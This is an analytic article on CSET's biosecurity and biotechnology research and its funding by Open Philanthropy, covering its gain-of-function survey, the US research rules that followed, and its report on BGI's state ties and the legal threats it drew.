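# Biotechnology and biosecurity research at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and its funding by Open Philanthropy

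## How CSET was funded and came to study biology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, in Washington, DC. It opened in early 2019 to study how new technologies affect national and international security. Most of its work concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but a smaller part concerns biology, including the oversight of research on dangerous pathogens and competition with China in biotechnology. For most of its existence, CSET has depended on one funder, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

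CSET's biology researchers work on two concerns, safety and economic strength. The safety concern includes *biorisk*, the risk of harm from pathogens or toxins, whether they escape from a laboratory by accident or someone releases them on purpose. *Dual-use research* is legitimate research whose results or methods could also help someone cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus infects human cells may help one group design a vaccine and another make the virus more dangerous. Such research is hard to regulate because the same experiment is sometimes both useful and dangerous.

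The *bioeconomy* is economic activity based on biological science, including medicines, crops, materials and manufacturing. It becomes a security matter when a country depends on foreign suppliers for something essential, or when a rival government tries to dominate an industry.

### The launch grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET and support its work on AI and security. CSET's goals covered AI, computing and "potentially other high-impact emerging technologies", which included biology only by implication. When Georgetown announced the centre, its founding director, Jason Matheny, said that demand for policy analysis on AI had grown much faster than supply, and that he wanted CSET to keep pace with demand before taking on other topics.

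Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it thought policymakers would need good advice on AI for many years. It expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, and it thought a major funding decision or new regulation could do a great deal of good or harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019.

Open Philanthropy also thought that the national security and foreign policy officials who would receive the advice were often too focused on technological superiority, meaning a lead over rivals. Superiority does not guarantee security, because a country can lead in a technology and still suffer a serious accident with it. Pursuing a lead can also start an arms race, or tempt one side in a crisis to strike first for fear of losing its weapons. Open Philanthropy thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make such dangers much worse.

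That argument was about AI, but it applies to pathogens with little change, because a laboratory accident does harm whichever country is ahead. It applies less well to research on Chinese biotechnology companies, where the worry is largely about which country is ahead. CSET later did both kinds of research.

Open Philanthropy published its reservations along with its reasons for the grant. It said that useful advice on emerging technology is hard to give and that the risks of advanced AI were still speculative, so the grant might come too early to do any good. It added that the grant might even do harm if CSET drew attention to AI and this led to premature regulation. Open Philanthropy still called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, in which a funder accepts many failures for a few large successes.

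Open Philanthropy's most concrete reservation was that Matheny might leave, in which case it wrote that it "would need to reconsider" its support. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence community. Open Philanthropy believed that he combined national security credentials with unusual attention to the risks of technology, and that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. The two organisations were also linked through Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, who had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. CSET's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account of the grant before publication, so it is probably a version that both sides were content with.

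### Matheny's departure and the 2021 grants

Matheny stayed for about two years. On March 8, 2021, CSET announced that he was joining the Biden White House, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nextgov's *Biden’s Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) described him as CSET's former director. He worked at the White House until June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), an article about alleged conflicts of interest in AI policy. Dewey Murdick, previously CSET's director of data science, took over the centre.

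In August 2021, five months after the White House appointment, Open Philanthropy made two further three-year grants to CSET. The larger, from its AI programme, was $38.92 million in general support, intended particularly for work on security and AI. The smaller, from its biosecurity and pandemic preparedness programme and under a different member of staff, was $3.33 million for a project on "the extent and risks of dual-use research in the biosciences". Open Philanthropy hoped the results would better inform policymakers about security.

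The two grants total $42.25 million. The *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists both under August 2021 but in separate programmes. CSET announced the money as a single increase of $42 million from its main funder. That figure almost certainly includes the biosecurity grant, so adding the grant's $3.33 million to it would count the grant twice.

CSET also announced that its total funding for 2019 to 2025 now exceeded $100 million. The launch grant and the two August grants total $97.25 million. Open Philanthropy had made another grant in January 2021, which is why The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, called the August money a third round. Other donors, such as the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, had also contributed. CSET's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) listed Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its tier for gifts of $100 million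 or more, so Open Philanthropy had given at least $2.75 million beyond the three large grants.

The $3.33 million marked for biology was a small share of this funding, about 8 percent of the August 2021 total and under 4 percent of the three large grants together. It is best treated as a minimum for what Open Philanthropy spent on biology at CSET, because general support is flexible and may also have paid for such work. Murdick praised general support for letting researchers choose important topics without short-term deliverables, and he told The Hoya of plans for new reports, some of them on biotechnology. The stated purpose of the $3.33 million closely fits the survey of pathogen research that CSET published in 2023.

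### Funding since 2025

CSET expected the 2021 money to last through 2025, and by the end of 2023 Murdick was promising to diversify its funding. The change is visible in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), where CSET thanked that year's donors. The only donors of $1 million or more were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and three foundations gave between $100,000 and $999,999 each. Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller sums. Open Philanthropy does not appear among the donors under either of its names.

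The list covers gifts made in one year, so Open Philanthropy could be absent from it while still making payments on an earlier grant. In September 2026, the cumulative list in CSET's *Funding Policy* still had Open Philanthropy alone in the top tier, under its old name, although Coefficient Giving (2025) had announced the new name on November 18, 2025. That tier now begins at $10 million, down from $100 million in 2023, so a reader who sees only the current list could underestimate Open Philanthropy's contribution by a factor of ten. The safest conclusion is that Open Philanthropy paid for most of CSET's first seven years and that the new money reported for 2025 came from elsewhere, in much smaller amounts. For comparison, the two August 2021 grants were worth about $14 million a year.

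Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, succeeded Murdick as CSET was adjusting to relying on other funders. She became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and has since become executive director.

To protect its independence, CSET requires staff to disclose outside interests that overlap with their work, and it reviews the disclosures regularly and whenever a new project starts. A researcher with a conflict may have to step aside or add a disclosure to the report. CSET also states that its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff's judgement. These rules are sensible, but they do little about the most common way a funder shapes a think tank, which is by deciding what to pay for. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wanted a study of dual-use research, and CSET produced one. The funder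 therefore helped to choose the subject, but this is not evidence that it chose the findings.

### The biology team

Anna Puglisi directed CSET's biotechnology work in its first phase. She had previously been the US government's National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia and had co-written *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013). She also had a first degree in biology. Her programme treated biotechnology as a national security issue and used data to examine research in key areas and the supply chains behind it, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Anna B. Puglisi*. It also looked for "ethical asymmetries", presumably differences between countries in the research they allow.

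Others on the team had scientific training. Caroline Schuerger, a research fellow, had a doctorate in molecular medicine, according to CNAS's *Dr. Caroline Schuerger*. In April 2023 she, Steph Batalis, Katherine Quinn, Amesh Adalja and Puglisi published a report on U.S. preparedness for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic. CSET said it offered steps the government could take, from basic research to approved treatments. The team's work already combined safety with economic strength, as in another report from these years, on vaccine manufacturing, which identified reliance on foreign manufacturers as a major weakness.

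In February 2023, Puglisi also testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, on China's education system and workforce. In September she appeared before the Senate's energy committee to discuss AI and the Department of Energy. Neither hearing was mainly about pathogens. She later left CSET for advisory and government posts, including senior policy adviser for biosecurity and biotechnology at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the Bush School of Government & Public Service's *Anna Puglisi*.

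Batalis, a research fellow, and Vikram Venkatram, a research analyst, then became the main public voices on biology. They and Quinn, a senior data scientist, are the only people named on CSET's *Biotech* page. The team is small for a centre that had 63 full-time staff in 2023, but biology now has a more formal place in CSET's research. In 2023 none of CSET's five lines of research was devoted to biology. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) listed "Bio-Risk" as a research area, which CSET has since renamed "Biotech". The new name suits a programme that now covers apprenticeships in drug manufacturing as well as the misuse of pathogens.

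Much of the team's output relies on CSET's datasets. These include a large merged set of academic publications, which CSET sorts into clusters of related research, and a similar set of patents, which it groups by their citations and the similarity of their text. In April 2025 Batalis and two colleagues used the publication data to examine how biologists were using AI in published research, a subject of conflicting accounts at the time. In August Quinn, Batalis and Rebecca Gelles began a series that used patent clusters to study the effect of research funded by the National Institutes of Health. This approach replaces anecdotes with counts, but it covers only what scientists publish or companies patent.

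The rest is advice and argument in shorter forms. CSET answers requests for information (RFIs), in which US agencies ask for public comment before they make or change policy. Batalis and Venkatram write op-eds, including one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the difficulty of screening orders for synthetic DNA, and brief officials in private. Testimony has become rarer, and none of the witnesses in CSET's published highlights for 2024 and 2025 came from the biology team.

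### What would count as influence

In its annual report for 2025, CSET wrote that its biotech team had briefed congressional staff, security agencies and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a body that Congress set up to advise it. CSET said these briefings were "directly informing executive branch policy and final NSCEB recommendations". Annual reports are also written for donors, so this claim needs support from independent records.

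Such records prove different things. An invitation to advise shows that officials thought a person worth hearing. Puglisi became a senior adviser to the NSCEB after her time at CSET, according to her Hoover Institution biography. Her years in counterintelligence could explain that appointment as well as her CSET reports could, and the appointment alone does not show which of her advice the commission took.

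A citation links an official document to a particular piece of work. CSET reported several citations by the NSCEB in 2024. But an official may cite a report for a background fact and decide on other grounds, or may add the footnote after deciding.

The adoption of a recommendation can be the most misleading evidence of influence, even though it looks like the strongest. In a busy debate, several groups often recommend the same thing, and officials may have settled on it before any of them published. CSET's work on American investment in Chinese AI companies is an example from outside biology. CSET wrote that President Biden's executive order on the subject "ultimately reflected some of the same policies" that its researchers had recommended, rightly leaving open whether their work had influenced the order.

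The evidence is much stronger when these things coincide, for instance when officials cite a CSET finding at the point where they adopt the matching recommendation, and few others had proposed it. Assessing the pathogen survey, the BGI report and the work on AI therefore requires asking separately who sought CSET's advice, what officials cited its work for, and which of its proposals became policy.

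## Measuring research that makes pathogens more or less dangerous

In August 2023 CSET published *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, a survey of research that alters pathogens. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) tried to establish how much of this research scientists publish, who does it and what it is for. They thank no funder in their acknowledgements, so any link to Open Philanthropy's $3.33 million grant is an inference from the matching subject.

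Such research had been controversial in Washington for more than a decade. In 2011 and 2012, two studies caused controversy because scientists had modified H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets, whose lungs resemble human lungs. In October 2014, after further biosecurity incidents, the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function (GOF) experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Funding resumed in 2017 under a framework that sent the riskiest proposals to a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) (Reason, 2025).

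The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument, because some people suspected that GOF research in Wuhan had produced the virus. By the time CSET published, Florida had banned GOF research and Congress had considered cutting National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for it. In March 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal panel, had also proposed a new system of oversight.

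### A broad definition

CSET defined GOF research as experiments that increase a pathogen's ability to cause disease, and loss-of-function (LOF) research as experiments that decrease it. A study qualified if it changed any of five things in either direction:

- how fast the pathogen grows or replicates;
- how severe the illness is, or how many infected cells or animals survive;
- how the pathogen spreads, including to new hosts;
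- how well it evades immunity;
- how well it resists drugs, vaccines or diagnostic tests.

The definition covers every pathogen, however mild, so it includes a weakened African swine fever virus that works as a vaccine for pigs, and influenza adapted to mice for testing antiviral drugs. The 2017 framework was much narrower. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that are likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease in people, and that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent.

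In the appendix, CSET defined the research by its aim, as work that "seeks" to change a pathogen's function, but elsewhere it sorted studies by their results. This inconsistency matters because CSET later argued that scientists often cannot predict the results.

### How CSET counted the papers

The team started from PubMed, a public database of about 37 million biomedical citations and abstracts. They kept experimental papers published since 2000 whose subject tags included both an animal and a pathogen or infection, which left 159,227 candidates.

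That was too many to read, so the team trained a classifier, a program that sorts papers by their text. Experts first wrote 201 labelling rules. For instance, the word "recombinant" counted in a paper's favour and the phrase "human trial" against it. Software combined the rules into a provisional label for each paper, and a neural network learned from those labels. CSET reported provisional labels for more than 900,000 documents but did not explain why this exceeded the 159,227 candidates.

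CSET's experts then checked the results by hand. From a sample of 200 papers, they estimated that the classifier found 80% of the qualifying papers (its *recall*). From another 1,000, they estimated that 58% of the papers it selected qualified (its *precision*). The experts agreed well when they judged the same 50 papers, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

These error rates make CSET's headline figure of about 7,000 papers hard to interpret. In its methods section CSET described the 7,000 as papers that the classifier had surfaced and that were "likely" to qualify. In its results it described them as an estimate of the papers that met its criteria. The two readings lead to different totals:

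| Meaning of "7,000" | Papers the classifier selected | Qualifying papers among them | Qualifying papers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the classifier | 7,000 | 4,060 | about 5,100 |
| Estimate corrected for both kinds of error | about 9,700 | 5,600 | 7,000 |

Both totals come to thousands of papers over two decades, which is enough to show that the research is common. They are too uncertain to support finer distinctions, such as comparing the size of this field with another. They also leave out work in other languages and work that companies keep private.

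The percentages in the survey are more reliable than the total. They come from 488 papers that the experts read and classified, so the classifier's false positives should not distort them much. A sample of that size gives a margin of error of about four percentage points on most of the main figures. The animal figures are less reliable because the team selected candidate papers partly by their animal tags and so probably missed some studies done only in cell cultures.

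### What the papers contained

Researchers at US institutions contributed to about 53 percent of the papers and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21 percent. Two-thirds of the papers involved more than one institution. American researchers' foreign partners were most often Chinese.

About 29 percent of the papers reported both GOF and LOF results. Among the rest, LOF was nearly twice as common as GOF. An estimated 24 percent of all the papers involved developing or testing vaccines. About 21 percent used serial passage, an old technique in which a pathogen evolves as it moves through a series of hosts or cell cultures. Serial passage requires no gene editing.

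Most of the work involved pathogens of moderate risk. US guidance assigns pathogens to four biosafety levels, with level 4 for the most dangerous. About 68 percent of the papers used pathogens at level 2 or slightly above it, 25 percent used level 3 pathogens, and fewer than 1 percent used level 4 pathogens. CSET could not check whether the laboratories had followed the guidance. Only 2 percent of the papers involved infecting ferrets, the animals used in the controversial H5N1 experiments.

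CSET concluded that GOF was less prevalent in the research than the policy debate implied, but its figures only partly support this. CSET reported the vaccine share for each type of paper and for all papers together, so the proportion of each type can be calculated. About 24 percent of the papers were GOF only and 47 percent were LOF only, and the serial passage figures give the same result. Including the papers with both results, slightly more than half of all the papers involved some GOF, though GOF on very dangerous pathogens is rare.

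By the same calculation, about 14 percent of the papers with any GOF result involved vaccine work, compared with 35 percent of the LOF-only papers. A rule that covered only GOF would therefore affect much less vaccine research than the 24 percent figure suggests. The calculation supports CSET's case on serial passage, since about 31 percent of the papers with a GOF result used it, compared with 21 percent overall.

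### Why CSET thought uniform rules would fail

CSET used these numbers to argue that regulators should not treat all gain-of-function research alike.

A rule restricting certain methods would also restrict work that weakens pathogens, including much vaccine research, because gain-of-function and loss-of-function experiments use the same methods. If the rule covered only gene editing and synthetic DNA, it would miss serial passage. CSET's evidence is strongest on this subject, but CSET went too far in describing a fifth of the studies as done "without access to" gene editing. A laboratory that uses serial passage may also own gene-editing tools.

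A rule could instead apply to results, such as a more transmissible virus. CSET objected that scientists cannot always predict whether a change will strengthen or weaken a pathogen, so a review before the experiment will miss some cases. This is plausible, and CSET found several studies in which researchers had deleted a gene to learn what it did. But CSET did not measure how often results were unexpected. The 29 percent of papers with both kinds of result cannot be used to estimate this, because the researchers may have planned to produce both.

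A rule could also apply to a list of pathogens. CSET pointed out that such rules don't cover anything not on the list, and that the danger also depends on the experiment. Experiments on pigs or monkeys, for example, carry a greater risk of infecting the people who handle the animals.

Together these points make a good case against any rule with a single, simple trigger, but a weaker one against rules that combine several triggers. The NSABB had already proposed a combined rule, according to Upworthy Science's *Are the gains from gain-of-function research worth the risks?*. It called for federal review of work reasonably expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, if the pathogen was likely to threaten public health or national security. CSET concluded that policymakers should "clearly define the subset of research that poses the greatest risk", but it did not propose a definition.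 It later set out a range of policy options in a 2024 toolkit on biological risk.

In the autumn of 2022, CSET also surveyed scientists about how they understood GOF research. Only 14 people replied, a response rate of 4 percent, and five of them gave incomplete answers. Some complained that officials did not understand the work and that the term "GOF" was vague. CSET inferred that researchers might avoid speaking publicly for fear of losing funding, though 14 self-selected replies can only suggest this.

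### Whether a broad survey can inform a narrow dispute

Most of the political argument concerns a very small number of experiments. Only three projects met the criteria for HHS review between 2017 and 2023, according to Upworthy Science, so a sample of 488 papers drawn from thousands could easily include none from those projects. Three is probably an undercount of the risky work, since critics have long held that the federal rules failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments, as Reason noted. CSET stated that its survey covered all pathogens, not only high-risk ones, and the survey was not designed to find such experiments.

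CSET answered that rules aimed at the small group would also affect the large one. Anyone drafting a rule therefore needs to know what else it might restrict, which is a good reason to do the survey. CSET's data can help estimate the harm a badly drafted rule would do, but not how likely a dangerous experiment is to cause a pandemic or whether its scientific value justifies the risk, which are the questions that most divide the two sides. Someone who fears that a single ferret experiment could go wrong will find little reassurance in learning that few papers involve ferrets.

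### Who used the survey

According to CSET (2023), *Nature* covered the survey in September 2023 in an article on the difficulty of regulating research with harmful pathogens. Two weeks later, Batalis and Schuerger wrote an op-ed for Think Global Health, which CSET announced under the title *Gain-of-Function Risk Is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2023). CSET also responded to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that year. Schuerger testified to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former senior officials that advises the government but cannot make rules.

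This record shows that CSET reached the right audience, but it is unconfirmed whether the Congressional Research Service or Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, ever cited the survey. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists options including independent federal review, a ban on federal funding, limits on where the research can be done, and the development of safer alternatives. Some of these fit CSET's advice, but they were familiar proposals with many supporters.

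CSET's April 2023 report on viral families recommended preparing for whole groups of related viruses, so that work on known members would help against a new one. Several of the families that most concern pandemic planners, including the influenza and coronavirus families, were also among the most common in the GOF survey. Another CSET report examined published research on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Nearly a third of the papers in the GOF survey concerned bacteria, and CSET thought work on resistance might be one reason. Both reports support CSET's point that research on altered pathogens often serves ordinary public health.

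### US rules since the survey

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued an oversight policy that brought dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential into one framework, with stricter review for the second group. This was close to CSET's advice to match the rules to the risk. But the NSABB had recommended something similar five months before CSET published, so the resemblance is weak evidence of CSET's influence.

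The policy did not last. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous" GOF research in some foreign countries and a suspension of such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. NIH implemented the order in June, according to the University of Maine. The agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. CSET had warned that broad rules would cover research of this kind.

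The permanent replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), is dated July 20, 2026, and prohibits federal funding for dangerous GOF research. An experiment falls under the ban if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". Research that only might meet this definition can receive federal funding after an independent federal body reviews it.

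The policy follows CSET's reasoning in one respect, by replacing the old list of regulated pathogens with what *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) described as an approach based on the potential consequences of the research. But five of the seven outcomes closely match changes that CSET counted as GOF, and CSET found those changes in about half of the papers it examined. Adapting influenza to mice, for instance, alters the range of hosts it can infect. The policy therefore relies almost entirely on its second condition, which is its vaguest part, to separate dangerous research from routine research.

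Scientists on both sides of the old argument have complained about this vagueness. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, 虎嗅网 reported. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, an outside reviewer of CSET's survey, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology also objected to the policy's broad categories, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But the government says in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several subjective rules with "a single, clear standard".

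The policy partly addresses the problem of unpredictable results. Researchers must keep assessing their work after it begins. If an experiment may have become dangerous GOF research, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. This is better than relying only on a review beforehand. However, the government can withdraw funding from researchers who fail to recognise and report an unexpected result, and bar them for up to five years. Cautious scientists may therefore avoid any experiment with an uncertain outcome, including the gene-deletion studies that CSET described.

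Two other gaps that CSET identified remain open. One was that most federal rules did not cover privately funded research. The new policy requires institutions that receive federal life sciences money to report any privately funded work of this kind, but leaves further controls to a working group.

The other gap concerns serial passage. NIH's long-standing biosafety guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so passage of an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the guidelines to all biohazards. The new scope would include unmodified agents that cause human disease, according to NIH's comparison of the old and proposed rules (2026). This would largely close the gap at NIH-funded institutions. NIH attributed the proposal to its own consultations, which began in September 2025.

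The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, which include China, according to 虎嗅网. The ban could matter a great deal, because Chinese institutions were the most common foreign partners of American ones in CSET's survey.

Agencies had until mid-November, 120 days from July 20, to explain how they would apply the policy. Projects that NIH had already flagged were to stay on hold until NIH published its guidance, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, 2026, still advised researchers to watch for that guidance.

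## China, BGI and the bioeconomy

On May 9, 2024, CSET published *China, Biotechnology, and BGI*, a report on BGI, a Chinese company that runs one of the world's largest DNA sequencing operations. Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units in DNA, and much of modern biology and medicine depends on it. Anna Puglisi, who had built up CSET's biotechnology programme and had left by the time the report appeared, wrote it with Chryssa Rask, a private equity investor.

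BGI grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and joined the Human Genome Project in 1999. In 2010 it bought 128 sequencing machines from the American company Illumina with money from the state-owned China Development Bank. Two companies in the group are now listed on Chinese stock exchanges. BGI Genomics sells sequencing and genetic tests, and MGI Tech makes sequencing machines. MGI owns Complete Genomics, a Californian manufacturer that BGI bought in 2013 with the US government's clearance.

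### The idea of a hybrid economy

CSET argued that China has a "hybrid economy", in which the line between private companies and the state is blurred. The government chooses industries it wants to dominate, favours Chinese firms in the home market and helps them raise money. These firms can then expand abroad at prices competitors struggle to match. CSET believed that China had done this with the telecommunications company Huawei and was doing the same with BGI. It warned that if the world's scientists came to rely on Chinese sequencing, Chinese firms and the Chinese government would gain access to their genetic data and research ideas. CSET was mainly worried about which country leads, a preoccupation that Open Philanthropy had criticised when it funded CSET.

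The best evidence for this argument comes from MGI's sales. In 2021 two Chinese ministries issued procurement rules favouring 315 local products, including MGI's sequencers. MGI's share of the Chinese sequencing market rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 39 percent in 2022, and the company described the shift to domestic products as an opportunity. CSET attributed the growth "at least partially" to government support, which is reasonable, since MGI was already growing before the rules. This part of the case would hold even if the state owned no shares in MGI.

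### People and money

CSET mapped the group by starting with five company disclosures from 2019 to 2022 and adding press releases, Chinese web searches and commercial databases. It found 445 related companies, banks, research institutions and branches. CSET said that it had not verified the companies' disclosures and that its list might be incomplete, partly because the parent companies are private and disclose much less.

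Several BGI executives had worked for the government. Mei Yonghong, an executive vice president of BGI Group, had been a mayor and an official in the science ministry. Such careers show that a company has connections, but many companies hire former officials. Xu Xun is a stronger example of ties to the state, because Xu held a senior post at BGI Group while directing a provincial state laboratory. BGI also runs China's national gene bank, so it performs at least one public function for the state.

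CSET's other main evidence was investment by government guidance funds, public-private funds meant to earn returns and advance the state's industrial policy. A government sponsor typically provides 20 to 30 percent of a fund's capital and raises the rest from state-owned enterprises, other companies and banks. By the end of 2022 China had set up 2,107 of these funds, which had raised about $920 billion. They can wait longer for a return than most private investors, which suits biotechnology because its products take years to develop.

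CSET concluded that several guidance funds had invested directly in both BGI and MGI. But many of its examples are investment firms that manage guidance funds alongside other money, and they could have used the other money to buy the shares. CSET acknowledged in a footnote that it could not tell which pool of capital one of these firms, Shenzhen Capital Group, had used to invest in BGI. That firm is state-owned, so the state was involved either way, but the role of the guidance funds is less certain than CSET's summary suggests.

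A share sale in 2020 is more direct evidence, because the money went to the company. BGI Genomics raised about $310 million from a small group of investors, including a fund manager that belongs to China's largest state investment company. CSET described all the investors as state-owned, but its own appendix lists one of them, Tianjin Liren, as a private fund set up by the investment firm Hillhouse Capital.

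CSET also pointed to financial behaviour that it considered abnormal, with mixed success:

- **Pledged shares.** At the end of 2022, BGI Genomics' controlling shareholder had pledged 51 percent of its stake as collateral, equal to 19 percent of the company. CSET compared the 19 percent with averages of 38 percent for private Chinese companies and 8 percent for state-owned ones, and placed BGI between the two. But it described those averages as shares pledged by controlling shareholders. If they are percentages of the controlling shareholder's stake, the right figure for BGI is 51 percent, which makes it look like a private company.
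- **A personal guarantee.** BGI's chairman and co-founder, Wang Jian, guaranteed 100 million yuan (about $14 million) of the company's debt. CSET thought political connections the likely explanation but gave no direct evidence. A founder backing his own company is at least as plausible.
- **Low debt.** Neither company had much debt or spare cash from its operations, so CSET inferred that they lived on money from shareholders, many of them linked to the state. But someone who buys shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, so a list of current shareholders does not show who financed the company's growth.
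- **Many subsidiaries.** CSET contrasted BGI's 177 subsidiaries, associates and affiliates with Illumina's 47 wholly owned subsidiaries. BGI's 80 direct subsidiaries are a fairer comparison, and that is still a large number for a company of its size.

### How much the state owns

CSET stated in its first key finding that a majority of shareholders had direct or indirect ties to the Chinese Communist Party. This claim counts every shareholder equally, so a fund with 0.06 percent of MGI counts as much as the founder, who has nearly half. CSET linked 34 of the 65 entries in its shareholder lists for BGI Genomics to the state, and 34 of the 45 for MGI. Its one-page summary, *Key Takeaways for “China, Biotechnology, and BGI”*, repeated the majority claim without giving the size of anyone's stake.

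CSET also reported combined stakes. About 59 percent of BGI Genomics' shares trade publicly, and through them state-linked and BGI-affiliated holders together control 57 percent of the company. At MGI, 77 percent of the shares trade publicly and the same two groups hold 69 percent of the company. These totals do not reveal how much belongs to the state, but the appendix does:

| Share of the whole company | BGI Genomics | MGI Tech |
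|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded | 59.3% | 76.8% |
| Held by BGI-related shareholders | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| Held by state-linked shareholders | 9.9% | 21.9% |
| Counted in both groups | none | 6.6% |
| Combined, without double counting | 57.4% | 68.7% |

The overlap at MGI consists of two investors connected to CITIC, a state-owned conglomerate. Wang Jian has by far the largest stake, listed as 52 percent in the main text, based on the company's 2022 prospectus, and 46.8 percent in the appendix. The figures probably differ because MGI sold shares to the public that year, which would have diluted his stake. CSET lists no party affiliation for Wang in its appendix, so about two-thirds of the combined 69 percent belongs to someone CSET did not class as linked to the state.

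The result is starker for BGI Genomics, where BGI-related shareholders account for more than four-fifths of the combined stake. All 12 of the state-linked public shareholders are fund or asset management companies, and several have foreign co-owners such as Deutsche Bank or Bank of Montreal. Such companies usually invest on behalf of clients, so their holdings are weak evidence that the state is steering BGI.

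CSET could not find the size of the privately held stakes. If state-linked investors owned every private share in both companies, and also owned the three public investors in MGI whose owners CSET could not trace, they would hold about 51 percent of each company. The true figure must be lower because the private shareholders include BGI Group itself and foreign investors, so a state majority is very unlikely in either company.

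Adding state and insider holdings together makes sense only if the insiders act for the state, which the ownership data was supposed to help establish. CSET's appendix marks BGI Group as affiliated with the party when listing MGI's private shareholders, but as unaffiliated when listing BGI Genomics' shareholders.

CSET cautioned that owning shares "does not necessarily translate to control". The Chinese government can also influence a company through procurement, loans and laws that compel it to share data, and CSET documented some of these. The report makes a good case that BGI benefits from state support and does some work for the state. According to its ownership figures, the founder and other insiders dominate both companies, while the state holds a substantial minority stake in MGI and a smaller one in BGI Genomics.

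### What CSET recommended

CSET advised the United States and its allies to protect their citizens' genetic data and limit foreign-controlled entities' access to it. It recommended that they help their own biotechnology companies compete and revise antitrust law to account for state-backed rivals. It also called for treating the research base as critical infrastructure, using government purchasing to turn research into products, and planning with allies against unethical uses of biology.

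CSET expected tariffs and export controls to be of limited use because early-stage biotechnology depends more on expertise and data than on traded goods. It did not propose banning federal purchases from BGI or MGI. Puglisi later told Congress that another company would always take BGI's place in the policy debate, so the United States should respond to China's system as a whole.

### BGI's and MGI's objections

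BGI rejected the report in a statement to National Review (*Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats*). It accused Puglisi of distorting public financial information and wrongly claiming that the government controlled the company. BGI compared the state's investments in it to those of American public pension funds, which hold shares in many companies without running them. It described itself as a private company owned by its founders and executives that does only civilian and scientific work.

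The pension fund comparison fits BGI Genomics' public shareholders fairly well but MGI less well, since one of MGI's investors is a state-owned group from Hubei province that invests to promote the local economy. The comparison also leaves out the procurement rules and the gene bank. BGI claims to do only civilian work, but National Review cited earlier Reuters reporting that BGI had worked with the Chinese military on genetic research to help soldiers cope with high altitude. BGI said it had refuted such reports.

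MGI did not respond to National Review, which noted that the company claims to be independent of BGI. CSET found that the two listed companies have separate parent companies but the same founder, Wang Jian, who was chairman of both. They may well operate separately, but having the same founder and chairman makes it hard to call them unrelated.

### The legal threats

On June 17, 2024, lawyers for BGI sent Puglisi a letter accusing her of defamation. They asked her and CSET to retract the report, and asked her to say she had been wrong and stop discussing the analysis. MGI's lawyers wrote in July to demand changes. Both companies had hired established American law firms in Washington, according to Puglisi's (2024) *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*.

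Puglisi said in her written testimony that the companies objected to three points: their ties to the government and each other, the advantages they gained from Chinese policy, and the idea that biotechnology is a matter of national security. At the hearing, she instead described the third point as China's use of genetic data, including data from ethnic minorities in Xinjiang.

Other researchers had received similar threats. In *Chinese Companies’ New Tactic to Stop Damaging Research*, McCabe and Mickle (2025) reported for The New York Times that Chinese companies had sued or threatened researchers in the United States, Europe and Australia nearly a dozen times in recent years. Even a threat that never reaches court can be expensive. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that Huawei threatened in 2019, was spending 219,000 Australian dollars on legal matters related to China,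 up from nothing in 2018.

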